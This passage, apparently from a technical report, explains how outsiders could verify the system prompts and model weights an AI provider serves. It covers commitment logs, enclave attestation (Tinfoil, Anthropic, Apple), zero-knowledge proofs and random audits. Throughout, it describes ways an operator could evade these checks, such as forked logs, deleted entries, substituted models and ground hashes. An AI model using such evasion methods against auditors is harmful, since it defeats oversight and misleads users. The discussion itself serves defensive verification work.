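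With a log, each user's software can reject any reply whose commitment doesn't come with an inclusion proof. xAI then has to log B's commitment, where the journalists can see it and ask why they have never received it. Since the server program uses only the latest entry for each product, xAI would have to either keep switching between A and B, which would appear in the log as alternating entries, or register a second product. Outsiders would learn that two prompts were in use, but not which users were getting which.

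A company can have innocent reasons for using several prompts. In late 2025, xAI's public files had separate prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. Each would need its own name in the log, as would any variant the company was testing on a fraction of its users.

The log's operator could also cheat by keeping one copy that contains B and another that doesn't, and showing each group a different one. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of chatbot conversations, treats such incompatible histories as the typical sign of a dishonest operator. The two copies have different roots, and no consistency proof can connect them, because neither history is a continuation of the other. Users, or software acting for them, still have to compare the roots they receive. If the operator signs the roots, two conflicting ones are proof of fraud that anyone can check.

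xAI should not keep the only copy of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026) proposes a system that screens AI agents' genetic designs for biological risks and keeps a log in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. The paper acknowledges that an administrator who controls both the log and the checking software could cut off the latest entries, or rewrite them and recompute the hashes. A shortened chain is still valid, so no one would notice the missing entries unless an outsider had kept the latest digest. In the Grok case, xAI could have deleted B from the log once A was back. An independent organization that had saved the log's root in the meantime would have been able to detect the deletion.

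### Opening an entry in a later dispute

Months or years later, xAI could open B for a court, regulator or journalist, and the log entry would show when that prompt went live. Because the commitment is binding, xAI could not substitute a milder prompt. It also could not hide a version, because the log would list every version that ran during the disputed period and a court could demand that xAI open each one.

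Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images and videos of her that Grok generated. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), Grok's system prompt is central to her claim. Her lawyers allege that it instructed the model to "assume good intent" and placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI* notes that they rely on instructions xAI had posted publicly. If xAI answered that a different prompt was running in January 2026, when Asato complained about the images, the court would have to depend on the company's internal records. With a log of commitments, the court could order xAI to open the entry for those days and check the text itself.

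A company can open a commitment to a court or regulator in confidence, without making the prompt public. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter already agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. If they added the salt, the regulator could check on which days the reported prompt was in use. The regulator would then have to keep the salt as secret as the prompt.

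If xAI lost the salt, or claimed to have lost it, nobody could open B, and even a whistleblower with a copy of the prompt could not prove that it matched. A judge might hold the loss against the company, but would have no way to tell an accident from a refusal. The danger is greatest in the kind of case xAI described, where someone bypasses the normal process and has good reason not to keep records. The server program could prevent this by not running any prompt until it has sent an encrypted copy of the text and salt to an outside custodian. Outsiders could confirm that it does so because the program is public.

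### When the prompt changes every week

In the summer of 2025, a log would have recorded many changes to Grok's prompt. The Decoder's account of the Times analysis mentions new versions on July 6, 11 and 15. One edit that month stopped Grok from searching the web for its surname, a search that had led it to a joke about "MechaHitler". In a log of commitments, that fix would look the same as the earlier instruction to be politically incorrect. People alerted to every edit, most of them harmless, will soon stop paying attention.

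xAI could make the alerts more informative by committing to each clause separately, so that outsiders see that the clauses on political topics have stayed the same while another has changed. It could also have an auditor read each new version and certify that it contains no instruction to favour a political view. A cheaper option is to open every entry after a fixed delay of, say, three months. People would then find out which changes had been harmless, and an employee tempted to slip in a political instruction would know that everyone was going to read it.

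## Serving private weights from attested servers: Tinfoil, Anthropic and Apple

Outsiders need evidence about the weights if they want to detect a retrained model as well as an edited prompt. Weights are harder to attest than a program because the server reads them from a disk after the enclave has started, so the launch measurement doesn't cover them.

An operator could build the weights into the software image that the hardware measures. Each model would then need a separate image of perhaps hundreds of gigabytes, even though the operating system, drivers and server program would be the same in all of them. Alternatively, as in Imamura's design, the measured server program can report a digest of the weights it loads, provided it hashes the same copy it then uses.

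### Tinfoil's Modelwrap

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, has the operating system check the model's weights. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes the method, called Modelwrap. Tinfoil uses it mainly for open models, whose weights anyone can download, but it also works for private ones.

The owner of a private model runs the Modelwrap tool on its own computer. The tool packs the model's files into a read-only disk image, divides the image into 4,096-byte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root of the tree is a 32-byte digest that changes if any byte of the image changes.

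The owner puts this root hash into a configuration file, which also lists the server software and the hardware the model needs. According to Tinfoil's documentation page *Backend infrastructure*, the hash of the configuration file goes into the kernel command line, a short list of settings that the operating system receives as it starts. The hardware measures that list. During start-up, the enclave checks the configuration file against the measured hash, then reads the root hash from the file.

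From then on, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity intercepts every read from the weight disk. It hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the expected root hash. If they differ, the server program gets an error instead of the data. The kernel does the whole check, so the server program needs no changes. Android phones have protected their system files in this way since 2013.

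The attestation report therefore describes a system that can load only the expected weights, even though it hasn't loaded them yet. This makes a substitution more conspicuous than in Imamura's design, where an operator can load new weights into the same measured server and only the reported digest changes. With Modelwrap, new weights need a new configuration file, which changes the launch measurement. Tinfoil usually keeps the configuration file in a public code repository and uses an automated process to calculate the expected measurements from it and record them in a transparency log.

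The checks add little overhead, by Tinfoil's own measurements. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, as expected, because each 4,096-byte block of the tree holds 128 digests and the whole tree is therefore 1/128 + 1/128² + … = 1/127 the size of the weights. Packing GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with files totalling 183 GB, took 4 minutes 5 seconds. Kimi K2, at 554 GB, took 13 minutes 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks than without, but this delay usually occurs only when the server starts. After that, the weights are in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), and dm-verity no longer slows anything down.

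It no longer protects anything either, so the GPUs need their own protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware in Nvidia's confidential mode protects the weights in GPU memory and on the links between the processors. Tinfoil's enclave checks each GPU's attestation during start-up and does not start if the check fails.

### Encrypting the disk

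None of this keeps the weights secret from Tinfoil, which could read an ordinary Modelwrap image on its own disks. To prevent this, the weights' owner can encrypt the image and give the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation.

Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) documents the encrypted format in version 0.2.1 of the software, as of July 2026. Tinfoil has since released a newer version, so details may have changed. The owner keeps a 64-byte master key. For each image, the software derives a separate encryption key from the master key, the image's root hash and an identifier, so an enclave that receives the key for one model can't use it to decrypt another.

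The format uses AES-XTS, a disk encryption method that hides the data but doesn't detect changes to it. The Merkle tree is still used to detect them. The software builds the tree over the unencrypted image, then encrypts the image and the tree together. The root hash in the configuration file is therefore a digest of the unencrypted weights, even when nobody outside the enclave can read them.

### Releasing the key only to approved code

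An owner that sends a key to an enclave has to check the enclave first, just as a customer does before sending a prompt. Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company that has since changed its name to Irregular, worked out a design for this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) considers an owner that wants to run its model on a cloud provider's machines, or on a customer's, without giving either of them the weights. The key reaches the enclave in five steps:

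1. The owner encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage. It puts the key in a key management system, which handles keys according to rules the owner sets.
2. The enclave starts, copies in the encrypted files and opens a secure connection to the key management system.
3. The enclave sends an attestation report that includes a public key it has just generated.
4. The key management system compares the measurement in the report with the one the owner has approved. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
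5. The enclave recovers the decryption key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

Unlike a customer facing a secret model, the owner can audit the enclave's program, build it and calculate the expected measurement for itself.

Much depends on where the key management system runs, because whoever controls it can release the key to unapproved code.

| Location | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
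| The cloud provider's own key service | The provider, or an intruder in the owner's cloud account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine that the owner controls | The owner must secure the machine and its network connection, and write code that checks attestations correctly |
| Inside the enclave | Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the owner may have to keep one running just to hold the key |

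The cloud service is the most convenient choice. For models whose theft would be especially dangerous, Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to a RAND Corporation report on securing weights. The report's requirements effectively mean that the key must stay inside an enclave.

The owner must also withdraw approval from old versions of the enclave program. Otherwise, an attacker who knew of a flaw in last year's version could run that version, pass attestation and receive the key. In NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, part of a reference design for serving proprietary models, the key broker records which version of the rules it applied each time it releases or refuses a key. An owner could use these records to check whether an outdated rule had let an old version through.

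In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, all parties should be able to inspect the enclave program's source code, so that the customer can check that it doesn't copy prompts and the owner can check that it doesn't leak weights. Anyone with the program could reverse-engineer it, so it must not contain the owner's secrets, including the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and operations). The program is therefore a generic loader that receives the architecture in encrypted form along with the weights, and it can run many different models without modification.

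This suits the owner, but the loader's measurement is the same whichever model it runs. A customer who checks the attestation learns that a trustworthy loader is handling the prompt, but not which model will answer it. In this design, the enclave does not report a digest of the weights to the customer. That would be easy to add, because the loader already has the decrypted weights in memory and could hash them there.

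*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a protocol in which the customer and the owner of the secret weights both check the same enclave. The secret weights are a LoRA adapter, a small set added to an existing model to adapt it to a particular task. The customer and the owner open separate connections to the enclave, and each sends a random challenge. The enclave answers each with an attestation report that covers the challenge, the connection's encryption key and the party's role. Because the report includes the role, nobody can use a report made for the customer to pass the owner's check. The owner sends the adapter's decryption key only after its own check succeeds, and the customer does the same with its request.

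The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic offers design principles but does not state that Anthropic serves Claude this way. Irregular described the paper as foundational research towards a future in which companies deploy powerful models with such guarantees. Neither document is evidence that customers using Claude today are connected to an attested server.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs a large attested service called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). An iPhone, iPad or Mac can send PCC requests that are too demanding for the models on the device. Apple designed the servers so that nobody but the user, not even Apple's own staff, can see a request. In its June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised that outsiders would be able to inspect the software on these servers. Apple records the measurements of all the code in a transparency log, and a device encrypts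 its requests only to servers whose attested measurements match an entry.

Apple also commits to publishing the software image of every production build, including the operating system, applications and all relevant executables, within 90 days of the build's log entry. A device may therefore be using a release that researchers can't yet examine. In October 2024, Apple also released the source code of some components and a research environment that runs the server software on a Mac (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*).

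The first independent academic study of PCC, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), reports that Apple's builds are not reproducible, so researchers can't confirm that the programs correspond to the published source code. It also found that the service did not always behave as the source code suggested. For example, the published code checks the signature on a token that a device sends with each request, but the servers accepted tokens with the signature blanked out.

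Apple has promised to publish software, but its lists of what researchers will get don't include the production models' weights. The research environment lets people run requests against "demonstration models". Dittmar and colleagues describe the models behind PCC as not openly accessible. This suggests that Apple keeps the production weights private, although Apple doesn't say so outright in any of its posts.

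How Apple measures those weights is less clear. The 2024 announcement states that "all code and model assets" on a server have the same integrity protection as the system files on a Mac, which the operating system won't load if someone has altered them. A PCC server should therefore detect an intruder's tampering with a model. But Apple commits to recording measurements of "all code running on PCC" in the log, and weights are data. The posts don't establish whether each production model has its own digest in the log, or whether a device would detect Apple replacing one model with another.

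Any answer is likely to be in Apple's security guide for PCC. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured the guide's table of contents in July 2026. One chapter covers "cloud-distributed assets" that can affect how a server behaves after it has started. If models arrive this way, the launch measurement alone can't identify them, which is the same problem that led Tinfoil to build Modelwrap.

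Even if the log covers the models, a user whose device accepts every logged release can't tell which one produced an answer. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrate the general problem with a small imitation of PCC that develops photographs. They ran two servers whose programs had different measurements, both in the log. The servers passed the same checks and returned identical images for all 27 test photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a small version of it almost perfectly. They don't suggest that Apple does this, but two logged releases with different models could pass a device's checks in the same way.

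The missing model identity was a practical problem for Dittmar and colleagues, who ran standard tests on PCC from December 2025 to early March 2026, using a Mac they had modified to send it their own questions. Apple announced a new model in January, so the team sent some of the earlier questions again to check whether the servers had switched to it during the tests. The answers had not changed, and the team concluded that the same model had been running throughout. This is reasonable evidence, but a slightly altered model could give the same answers to a small sample of questions.

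PCC's model also scored noticeably lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, than Apple had reported, even when the team asked the questions the way Apple had in 2024. The team suspected that differences in configuration were mostly responsible, but could not rule out that Apple was running a slightly different model from the one it had tested. If Apple had published a digest of the tested weights with its scores, and the servers had attested to a digest of the weights they were running, the team could have compared the two without seeing any weights.

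In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple had built its newest models with Google, using technology behind Google's Gemini models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control over the software and that its devices will trust only software it has approved. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent hardware makers. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the service. These measures make attestations harder to forge, which matters more now that the machines are in another company's buildings, where physical attacks on enclaves are a concern.

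Under the extension, Apple has private weights on someone else's hardware, which is the situation Pattern Labs and Anthropic had in mind. Yet the post is almost entirely about protecting users' data. Apple promises to publish all the binaries, as before, and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. It does not promise to publish weights or their digests, and it plans to give further technical detail in an update to the security guide later in 2026.

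### What a digest of weights gives away

Unlike a short prompt, privately trained weights don't need a salt to prevent guessing, but a plain digest still lets anyone who already has the weights recognise them.

Suppose a vendor charges a premium for a "proprietary legal model", serves it with Modelwrap and publishes the root hash. A customer can download the leading open models, pack each one with the same tool and compare the root hashes. If one matches, the vendor is selling a free model under another name. The comparison works because Tinfoil made the packing reproducible so that customers could verify open models.

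Modelwrap adds a salt to the tree, but it calculates the salt from the model's name and version, which the enclave reads from the attested configuration. Anyone who can read the configuration can therefore calculate the salt. If the owner packs a private folder without giving a version, Modelwrap uses a hash of the folder's contents as the version. The owner may then accidentally publish a second plain digest of the weights as part of the model's name.

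The customer's test catches only a careless vendor, because changing a single weight or adding an empty file to the folder produces a completely different root hash. A match is strong evidence that the vendor is passing off an open model, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it isn't.

An honest operator may also want to prevent the comparison. A bank screening payments with an unmodified open model may not want fraudsters to know which one, since they could download it and practise getting past it. The bank can add a file of random bytes to the folder before packing it. The root hash then depends on bytes no outsider knows, which makes it a hiding commitment. A customer paying for an original model has the opposite interest and could reasonably ask the vendor for a plain digest.

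Plain digests also show when two services use the same private weights. If a company sells one model under two brands at different prices, customers who compare digests will find out. As with a prompt, anyone who obtains a leaked copy of the weights can use the digest to confirm that it is genuine.

Publishing separate digests for parts of the weights can reveal more than publishing a single digest. Many companies start from an open model and train it further, and some training methods leave large parts of the original unchanged. LoRA, for example, normally leaves all the original weights unchanged and puts everything new in an adapter. If the owner published a digest of every block, outsiders could match the unchanged blocks to the open model and identify the private model's origin. A single digest over all the weights avoids this. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*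 uses one digest to cover both the base model and its adapter.

Fixed-size blocks from two files may not match even when the files contain the same weights, because a few extra bytes near the start of one file shift everything after them. Hashes of whole layers would be easier to compare.

Modelwrap publishes only the root, and its encrypted format hides the rest of the tree. But an owner that later wanted to prove something about one block, to an auditor for example, would have to reveal part of the tree. Each node holds 128 digests, so an inclusion proof for one 4,096-byte block contains the digests of the 127 blocks beside it. The auditor could compare these digests, which cover about half a megabyte of weights, with those of open models. A random, secret salt would prevent the comparison, because dm-verity mixes its salt into the hash of every block. The owner could send the salt to the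 enclave with the decryption key. Adding a random file to the folder would not prevent the comparison, because it changes the root but not the hashes of other blocks.

### File sizes and other clues

The public reference to a Modelwrap image includes the position where the tree begins, which equals the size of the image in bytes. Models often use two bytes for each weight, so a 140 GB image probably has about 70 billion weights. A private model made by further training an open one will usually be almost exactly the size of the original, so outsiders can use its size to narrow down which open model it came from. Encryption does not hide the size. To hide it, the owner would have to pad the image with meaningless data, which would take up storage and increase loading time.

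An expert can also narrow down the possible architectures from the configuration file, which lists the server software and the hardware the model needs. The generic loader in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design avoids this leak because the architecture comes with the encrypted weights. Dittmar and colleagues found that requests from a Mac to Apple's service specify the model, the adapter and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and that the basic server model was called "instruct_server_v1.base". Such a name reveals little about the weights, and Apple could keep it while changing the model behind it.

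### What customers can check

When a customer uses Tinfoil's own inference service, Tinfoil's client software verifies the attestation of a router, an enclave that passes requests to the models, before sending a prompt. The router verifies the enclave that runs the requested model and compares its measurement with the latest release in that model's public repository. The list that links each model to its repository is part of the router's measured program, so Tinfoil can't quietly redirect a model's name to another repository.

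Because the router accepts the latest release, these checks still succeed after Tinfoil changes the weights. To detect a change, a customer has to record the release or the root hash and compare it with a later one. The router publishes the release and the expected measurement for every model it serves, so this is fairly easy to automate. For an open model, the customer can also rebuild the image and confirm that the root hash belongs to the published weights. If a company used Modelwrap to serve a private model, its customers could only learn whether the weights had changed, by comparing the root hash with earlier ones.

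The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design would let customers inspect the enclave program's source code and confirm, before sending a prompt, that this program will handle it. This is useful evidence about privacy, but customers could not tell which Claude model was answering, or whether Anthropic had replaced it since the day before, unless Anthropic added a digest of the weights to the attestation.

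An iPhone checks the PCC software automatically, and its owner can look up which software handled past requests. Researchers can download that software and look for flaws. But Apple's posts don't describe a way for owners or researchers to compare the production model with the one Apple tested, or with the one that ran the week before.

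## Zero-knowledge proofs about committed weights

Everything customers learn from Tinfoil's or Apple's servers depends on a chip reporting correctly, and the chip reports at best a digest of a private model. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the chip, and it lets the operator prove facts about the committed weights, such as a test score, without revealing the weights.

### What the operator proves

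The operator publishes c = Commit(w; r), where w stands for the weights and r for the salt. A customer sends an input x and gets back an output y. A public procedure f describes how to run the model: given weights and an input, it returns an output. The operator then proves that it knows a w and an r for which

c = Commit(w; r) and y = f(w, x).

Everyone can see c, x, y and f. The first equation ties the secret weights to the published commitment, and the second requires that those same weights turn x into y. The customer needs both, because with only the second, the operator could make up weights that answer "yes" to every question. The first equation alone would show only that c commits to something.

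Because the proof has knowledge soundness, it also shows that the operator holds the weights. Knowledge soundness means that a procedure called an extractor could recover w and r from any program that reliably produces valid proofs. The extractor is used only in the security argument, to show that a prover without the weights would almost certainly fail.

Because the commitment is binding, separate proofs about c concern the same weights, which is how the insurance company in the first section could link later decisions to the audited model. The operator never opens c, but the customer learns more about its contents from each proof. The customer can't assume anything the proofs don't cover. For example, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof about hidden weights does not show how large the model effectively is.

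Most chatbots pick each word partly at random, so f also needs a random seed. An operator that chose the seed could run the model repeatedly with different seeds and generate a proof for whichever answer suited it best. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, prevents this by deriving the seed from a random number that the client sends.

### Turning a model into equations

Two papers turned this relation into a tool for auditing secret models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proves benchmark results using zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses a system called ZkAudit to prove facts about a model and its training data. Both methods first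 rewrite the model's arithmetic as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime.

Multiplying a row of weights by a row of inputs and adding up the results is the commonest operation in a neural network. The prover writes down the running totals m₁, m₂, and so on, and the equations require

mᵢ₊₁ = mᵢ + wᵢxᵢ.

For functions that have no simple formula in this arithmetic, the prover uses a table of permitted input-output pairs and shows that each pair it used is in the table. Division needs a trick, because the result has to be a whole number. To show that b is a/d rounded to the nearest whole number, ZkAudit requires

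2a + d = 2d·b + e, with 0 ≤ e < 2d.

For a = 7 and d = 2, the left side is 16, and only b = 4 and e = 0 fit. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rounded down instead, accuracy on a standard image test fell by about 10 to 11 percentage points.

Arithmetic modulo a prime also wraps around. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 equals 1, so if the equations were poorly designed, an operator could replace a 15 with a 1 and still pass the check. Solberg uses a prime of about two billion and proves limits on the size of every quantity, so no equation can hold only because of wrapping.

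The prover combines the equations into polynomials, commits to these, and reveals their values at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree n can agree at no more than n points, so the verifier would almost certainly detect a false equation. The verifier therefore does not need to check the equations one by one, and checking can take seconds when proving takes hours.

Some proof systems, including the one South and colleagues use, need public parameters generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, much as the committer could cheat in a Pedersen commitment if it knew how g and h were related. South and colleagues rely on a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe if at least one contributor destroyed their share. Sable builds its commitments from hash functions and needs no such ceremony.

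### Proving a benchmark score

In South and colleagues' scheme, a provider runs its private model on a public test set and proves that the model produced each answer. Every proof contains H(W), a hash of the weights, so anyone can check that the hash is the same in every proof and count the correct answers. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that a model with the same H(W) gives it. The danger, which the paper compares to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, is that a vendor could make a model safer in a way that lowers its performance, publish the safety results, and then serve the version without the changes.

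H(W) has no salt, so anyone with a leaked copy of the weights could use the hash to identify them, as with the digests in the previous section. If the provider publishes every answer, a competitor could train a copycat model on the answers, and outsiders could search them for biases that the provider had not meant to disclose. The provider can avoid both risks by making a further proof that checks all the individual proofs and reveals only the final score.

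South and colleagues proved several kinds of model on ordinary processors with a great deal of memory:

| Model | Parameters | Time per proof | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| Older type of language model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.1 million | 142 s | 16 GB |
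| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

The proving key is a file that the prover needs in memory. Proving time depends on how many operations a model performs, which is why nanoGPT takes longer than an image generator with four times as many parameters. Each nanoGPT proof covers one token and takes 46 minutes, so proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would take more than three days. Verifying each proof takes 2.7 seconds.

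Users would not wait that long for an answer, so South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove". The provider answers at once, records the input and output, and produces the proof later, perhaps only if someone asks. The delay weakens the guarantee slightly, because a late proof shows that the provider has a committed model that gives this answer, but not that this model produced the original answer.

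### From training data to audit questions

A benchmark score tells a copyright holder nothing about whether the model learned from her photographs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore extend the chain of proofs back to the training data:

1. The trainer publishes a commitment to each item in the dataset.
2. Public random numbers determine the order in which the training process uses the items, so the trainer can't choose an order that steers the result.
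3. The trainer proves each step of training, starting from random weights or a public model, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
4. An auditor sends a question in the form of a function F, and the trainer publishes F(data, weights) with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

Without step 3, the trainer could commit to an innocent dataset and train on another.

The team tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and on a small film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while verification took about 10 milliseconds. On three image datasets, the provable version of training reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

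The cost of an audit depended heavily on what was being checked. To check whether a recommender was suppressing a film, the team estimated the film's rank from a random sample. An estimate within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while one within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. (By the bound they used, those sample sizes correspond to 90% confidence.) A copyright check on 1,020 flower images cost $108. It compared features of each training image with features of the copyright holder's picture and proved that none were similar. The most expensive audit, which tested how the recommendations would have differed under changed training inputs or settings, required proving the training twice and cost $8,456.

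The image models started from public pre-trained weights, so the copyright check covered only the images used in further training. An auditor would need evidence about the pre-training to rule out earlier use of an image. ZkAudit also doesn't protect against data poisoning, where someone alters training data to make the model misbehave.

Later systems have applied the idea to language models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step on a single example, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and each step updated only a small adapter. At the slower rate, proving a million examples on one machine would take nearly eight years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of the same size and proves only parts of a 512-token training check, which takes at most 131 seconds. Committing to the weights adds a little over two minutes per billion parameters.

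### What it costs to prove a language model

Proofs that a language model produced an answer have come to require much less computation since nanoGPT. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for several sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on ordinary processors. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a figure from a 2025 preprint for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but warns that the preprint describes no experimental set-up. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) re-ran zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model of similar size.

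The largest language model with a published proving speed appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which it uses for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the system that proves its inference. Solberg compares FlashProve's performance with Sable's.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Source |
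|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 526 s for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 388 s for one inference | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 150 s per token, on one processor core | noze |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens (0.023 s per token), on one GPU | Solberg |
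| Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | 0.009 s per token, on one GPU | Solberg |

Sable proves every token of a reply, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, but by default each one processes a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next one, which takes about nine seconds of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard.

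Routine proving is still well out of reach for frontier models. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. At these rates, a company that answers its customers with 1,000 GPUs would need tens of thousands more to prove every answer. It would also have to keep conversations short, because FlashProve's published speed is for 1,024 tokens and Sable's longest proof covers 16,384, while leading commercial models accept hundreds of thousands. FlashProve has fairly been called "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

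The model in the proof also differs from the model that customers use. Commercial servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from run to run, so these systems prove a whole-number version of the model instead. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's version of Maverick at 91% to 93%. A provider that wants to prove its answers exactly must therefore serve the whole-number version too. Customers who are willing to trust a chip maker can avoid most of this burden with an audit inside an enclave.

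### What the proofs give away

Both 2024 systems reveal the model's architecture, because the verifier has to know which equations to check. For many AI companies the architecture is a trade secret, and the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic in the previous section encrypts it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's design that builds on similar ideas, hides details such as the number of layers by giving every proof the shape of a fixed public profile. It does not yet hide which broad type of architecture a model uses.

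Repeated proofs can also expose the committed weights. Sable commits to the weights through an error-correcting code, which treats a row of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's values at many points. Each proof reveals a few of these values. Because n values determine a polynomial with n coefficients, someone who collects enough proofs can solve for the weights. Solberg estimates that this would take about 20,000 proofs and recommends the current version of Sable only for open models.

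Mixing random numbers into the polynomial postpones the problem. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million windows in batches of 24. A service that proved a billion requests a day, with one window each, would use up the commitment in under half an hour and then need a new one. Song removes the limit by checking the revealed values inside a second zero-knowledge proof, so no outsider sees them.

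*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method, but it reveals some of the weights directly to the customer. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens those along a path through the network. The customer needs the weights along that path to check that part of the calculation, which takes about 12 milliseconds.

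### Checking a random sample

A provider can avoid most of the cost by proving only a few answers, provided it can't predict which ones. Suppose it cheats on a fraction p of requests, and an auditor picks k of them at random and demands proofs. Each check misses the cheating with probability 1 − p, so all k miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching the provider at least once is therefore

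1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of requests with cheating | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |

An auditor needs about 3/p checks for a 95% chance. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the service handles, so random checking adds proportionately less work for a large provider than for a small one.

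The formula assumes that a check always catches an answer from a substituted model. With "predict, then prove", a provider that used a cheaper model can still pass whenever the committed model gives the same answer. Suppose a cheaper image classifier agrees with the committed one on 98% of pictures, and the provider uses it for a tenth of requests. Only 0.2% of answers would then fail a check, and the auditor would need about 1,500 checks instead of 29. This is less of a problem for long text, because two language models will rarely write the same passage.

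Random checks work against habitual cheating but are nearly useless against a provider that cheats once, when a lot of money is at stake. If one request in a million is dishonest, 3,000 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding a dishonest one. The customer negotiating with the vendor's sales agent should therefore demand a proof of that negotiation. South and colleagues suggest that a user could pay for such a challenge and collect a reward if the provider fails. For users who challenge a random fraction q of answers, at a cost of C per proof, they propose a reward of C/q. Not producing the proof must count as failing the challenge, because otherwise a provider could avoid failing by reporting a technical fault each time.

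Someone other than the provider has to choose the requests. Some designs replace the auditor with a hash of the provider's own records, but then the provider can alter the records slightly and try again until the hash selects only honestly computed parts. Song, who checks random parts of a single computation, allows for 2^64 such attempts. If half of the computation is bad, 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^−105, so after 2^64 attempts the provider's chance of escaping detection is about 2^−41. With samples the provider could not influence, 41 would give the same confidence. Song's default settings also tolerate a provider that skips just under half of the computation, and catching one that skips a tenth would take 691 samples instead of 105.

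### IMMACULATE

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, combine random checks with a way to audit ordinary floating-point models. Their method works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its reference model, which runs at full numerical precision.
2. For each request, it runs its usual, less precise version and records the logits, the scores from which the model picks each token. It returns a salted commitment to these records with the answer.
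3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. Once it has the answer, it reveals who it is and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the reference model along the same sequence of tokens and proves how far the recorded scores were from the reference scores.

The commitment in step 2 stops the provider from inventing better records after it learns of the audit. In step 4, the reference model has to follow the tokens already chosen because a small rounding difference could otherwise change one word and cause the two outputs to differ from that point on.

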